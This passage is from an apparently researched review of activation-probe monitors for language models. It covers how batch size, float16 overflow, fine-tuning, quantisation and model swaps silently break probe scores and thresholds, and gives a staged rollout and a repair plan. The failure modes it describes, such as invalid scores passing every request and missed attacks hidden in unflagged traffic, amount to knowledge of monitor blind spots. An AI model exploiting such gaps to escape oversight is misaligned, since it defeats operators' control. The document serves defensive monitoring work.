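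This is mostly reassuring for a probe that reads only the prompt. But if the probe reads the model's answer, an investigator who reruns a flagged conversation may get no alarm. Running the stored answer through the model again, instead of generating a new one, mostly avoids this problem. Khatri also suggests using software whose results don't depend on batch size, and asks researchers to report how many individual verdicts change.

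One configuration failed completely because Gemma 3 4B produced values above 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can represent. As a result, 80% of the stored results weren't valid numbers. In most programming languages, testing whether an invalid number exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a monitor could let every request through without anyone noticing, unless its code treats an invalid score as a fault.

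The reassuring results are limited because production systems often use larger batches, and because the two tasks are easier than detecting attacks at a very low false positive rate. A company should measure how often its verdicts change at its own threshold.

### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a model, quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits) or replacing it can each damage a monitor in two ways. The direction that separates attacks from harmless requests may move away from the probe's direction, which lowers the AUC. All the scores may also shift together, which doesn't change the AUC but leaves the threshold in the wrong place. The old probe can't be used at all on a replacement model whose activation vectors have a different length.

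Duan (2026) tested the first kind of damage in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training probes for four properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, freezing them, and applying them to updated versions of the same models. After quantisation, 0.8% to 3.3% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC. The share was 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model.

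Large losses were also more common for some properties than others, affecting 57% of probes for personal information but only 8% of probes that tell unsafe requests from ones that merely sound alarming. Retraining probes on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still there in a different direction. The percentages come from 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and seed, but these cover only two models, and many of the same combinations failed under each type of fine-tuning. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

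Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) seems to contradict this. Probes trained on four base models kept almost the same AUC on their chat versions and on distilled versions, which other developers had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The changes in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so part of such a rotation may not affect it. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of alarming but safe prompts paired with unsafe ones, and Duan used the same prompts for the most stable of the four properties.

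A model update can change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold even if the AUC stays the same. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the false positive rate to 15%.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false positive rate, and ran 18 tests across 16 updates of public models. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean 1.4 million extra false alarms on ten million requests. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test, and every probe would still have counted as fit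 for use under Duan's criteria.

Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first of two phases. The phases differed in both update type and prompt format, so the study can't show which difference made the first phase worse.

Quantisation also needs a threshold check. It rarely reduced the AUC much in Duan's tests, but a small drop in AUC can accompany a large change in behaviour. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports a related example, in which a small language model approves or rejects commands. Quantisation lowered the model's AUC from 0.895 to 0.830, while the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%. These figures describe the model's own decisions, not a probe's.

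### Repairing a probe after an update

Duan repaired probes without new labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $x'$ back to its old counterpart. The old probe then takes $Ax'$ as input. By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, and none needed its scores recalibrated.

That criterion concerns only the AUC. When Shire and Kim fitted maps of this kind, the AUC held up but the false positive rate often didn't return to its target. With one type of map, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests in each of three groups, and with another in three to six of nine. The threshold therefore still needs to be reset after realignment.

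Resetting the threshold is easier. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In the first phase, this returned the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But measuring how many attacks the probe now misses requires labelled attacks. The stored prompts also need to resemble current traffic. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another dataset.

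### Probes for a different model

Realignment needs an old and a new activation for each text, and somebody has to fit a map for every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and compute its angle to the vector of each anchor $a_i$:

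$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If a second model's activations were a rotation of the first's, all the angles would be identical, so a probe trained on the first model's angles would work on the second. The second model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

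The probes transferred fairly well between real models, even though real models aren't exact rotations of each other. In each type of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target model. For detecting unsafe answers, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between two models with activations of the same length.

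Transfer also failed in some cases. A transferred probe had an AUC of only 0.52 when predicting whether a mathematical solution by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would be correct, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. On the first safety dataset, transfer to the same model gave an AUC of 0.58, but this estimate is very noisy because few of the model's answers were unsafe.

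Bakker and Louizos also report that their probes withstand fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. But they tested this on XSTest, where Duan's ordinary probes were already fairly stable, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with a more fragile property. Losses were also larger when they measured detection at a 10% false positive rate instead of AUC. A transferred probe is a good starting point for a new model when labels are scarce, but it needs a new threshold and a test on that model's traffic.

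### From offline test to full use

A company can reduce the damage from a bad threshold by expanding the monitor's powers in stages. The studies support several of the tests, but the order and the conditions for moving to the next stage are matters of engineering judgment.

| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Runs the exact model, number format, probe and threshold on stored data, including kinds of text absent from training | Published tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gao and Khatri |
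| Silent running | Runs the monitor as a shadow deployment | Published example from Anthropic; duration and pass mark are judgment |
| Limited use | Acts on a small share of traffic, with a person deciding on each alarm | Engineering judgment |
| Full use | Covers all traffic and keeps a quick way to switch the monitor off | Engineering judgment |
| Repeated tests | Returns to the offline test after any change on a list agreed in advance | Published evidence for several changes; the schedule is judgment |

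Silent running can measure the alarm rate on real traffic, but it reveals very little about missed attacks. In the example with ten million requests, the detector misses about nine attacks among 9.9 million unflagged requests. Reviewers who sampled the unflagged requests at random would find one missed attack in about every 1.2 million they read. The company should therefore also run known attacks through the live system.

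Limited use on one per cent of the traffic in the example would produce about 700 alarms and, on average, one real attack. That is enough to measure how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree, but not how well the monitor detects attacks. A company can't get the cost of human review from Gao's audit, which doesn't measure it.

The repeated tests need named triggers, because a team that updates the model may not know that a probe depends on it.

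| Change | What to test again | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new model | AUC, false alarms on harmless requests and misses on labelled attacks | Duan; Shire and Kim |
| Quantisation | The same, perhaps on a smaller sample | Duan; *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* |
| Batch size, number format or chip | Changed verdicts on identical requests, and invalid scores | Khatri, though the chip's separate effect is unknown |
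| New product or longer prompts | Both error rates on data from the new use | Kramár and colleagues |
| New rule for combining scores across a session | False alarms per session | Gao |
| New kind of attack, or a fixed period without a test | Attacks by people who adapt to the monitor | Engineering judgment |

### What to do when a test fails

Gao's procedure abstains when the data can't support a threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms. That is sensible in an audit, but in a live product it would leave users unprotected. The company needs another monitor ready before the test begins. It could keep the previous model in service with the probe and threshold that passed on it. It could also use a language model that reads the conversation as text and so doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations, but it would have to reserve the extra compute for that language model in advance.

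The repair depends on what failed. If only the false positive rate moved, resetting the threshold on recent harmless requests may be enough. If the AUC fell, the team can try realignment and then reset the threshold. If that doesn't restore detection of labelled attacks, the team should retrain the probe on the new model. If the retrained probe still fails, that suggests this type of probe can't extract the information at that layer, and the text-based monitor should stay in place. After any repair, the probe should repeat the offline test and silent running before it can block anything.
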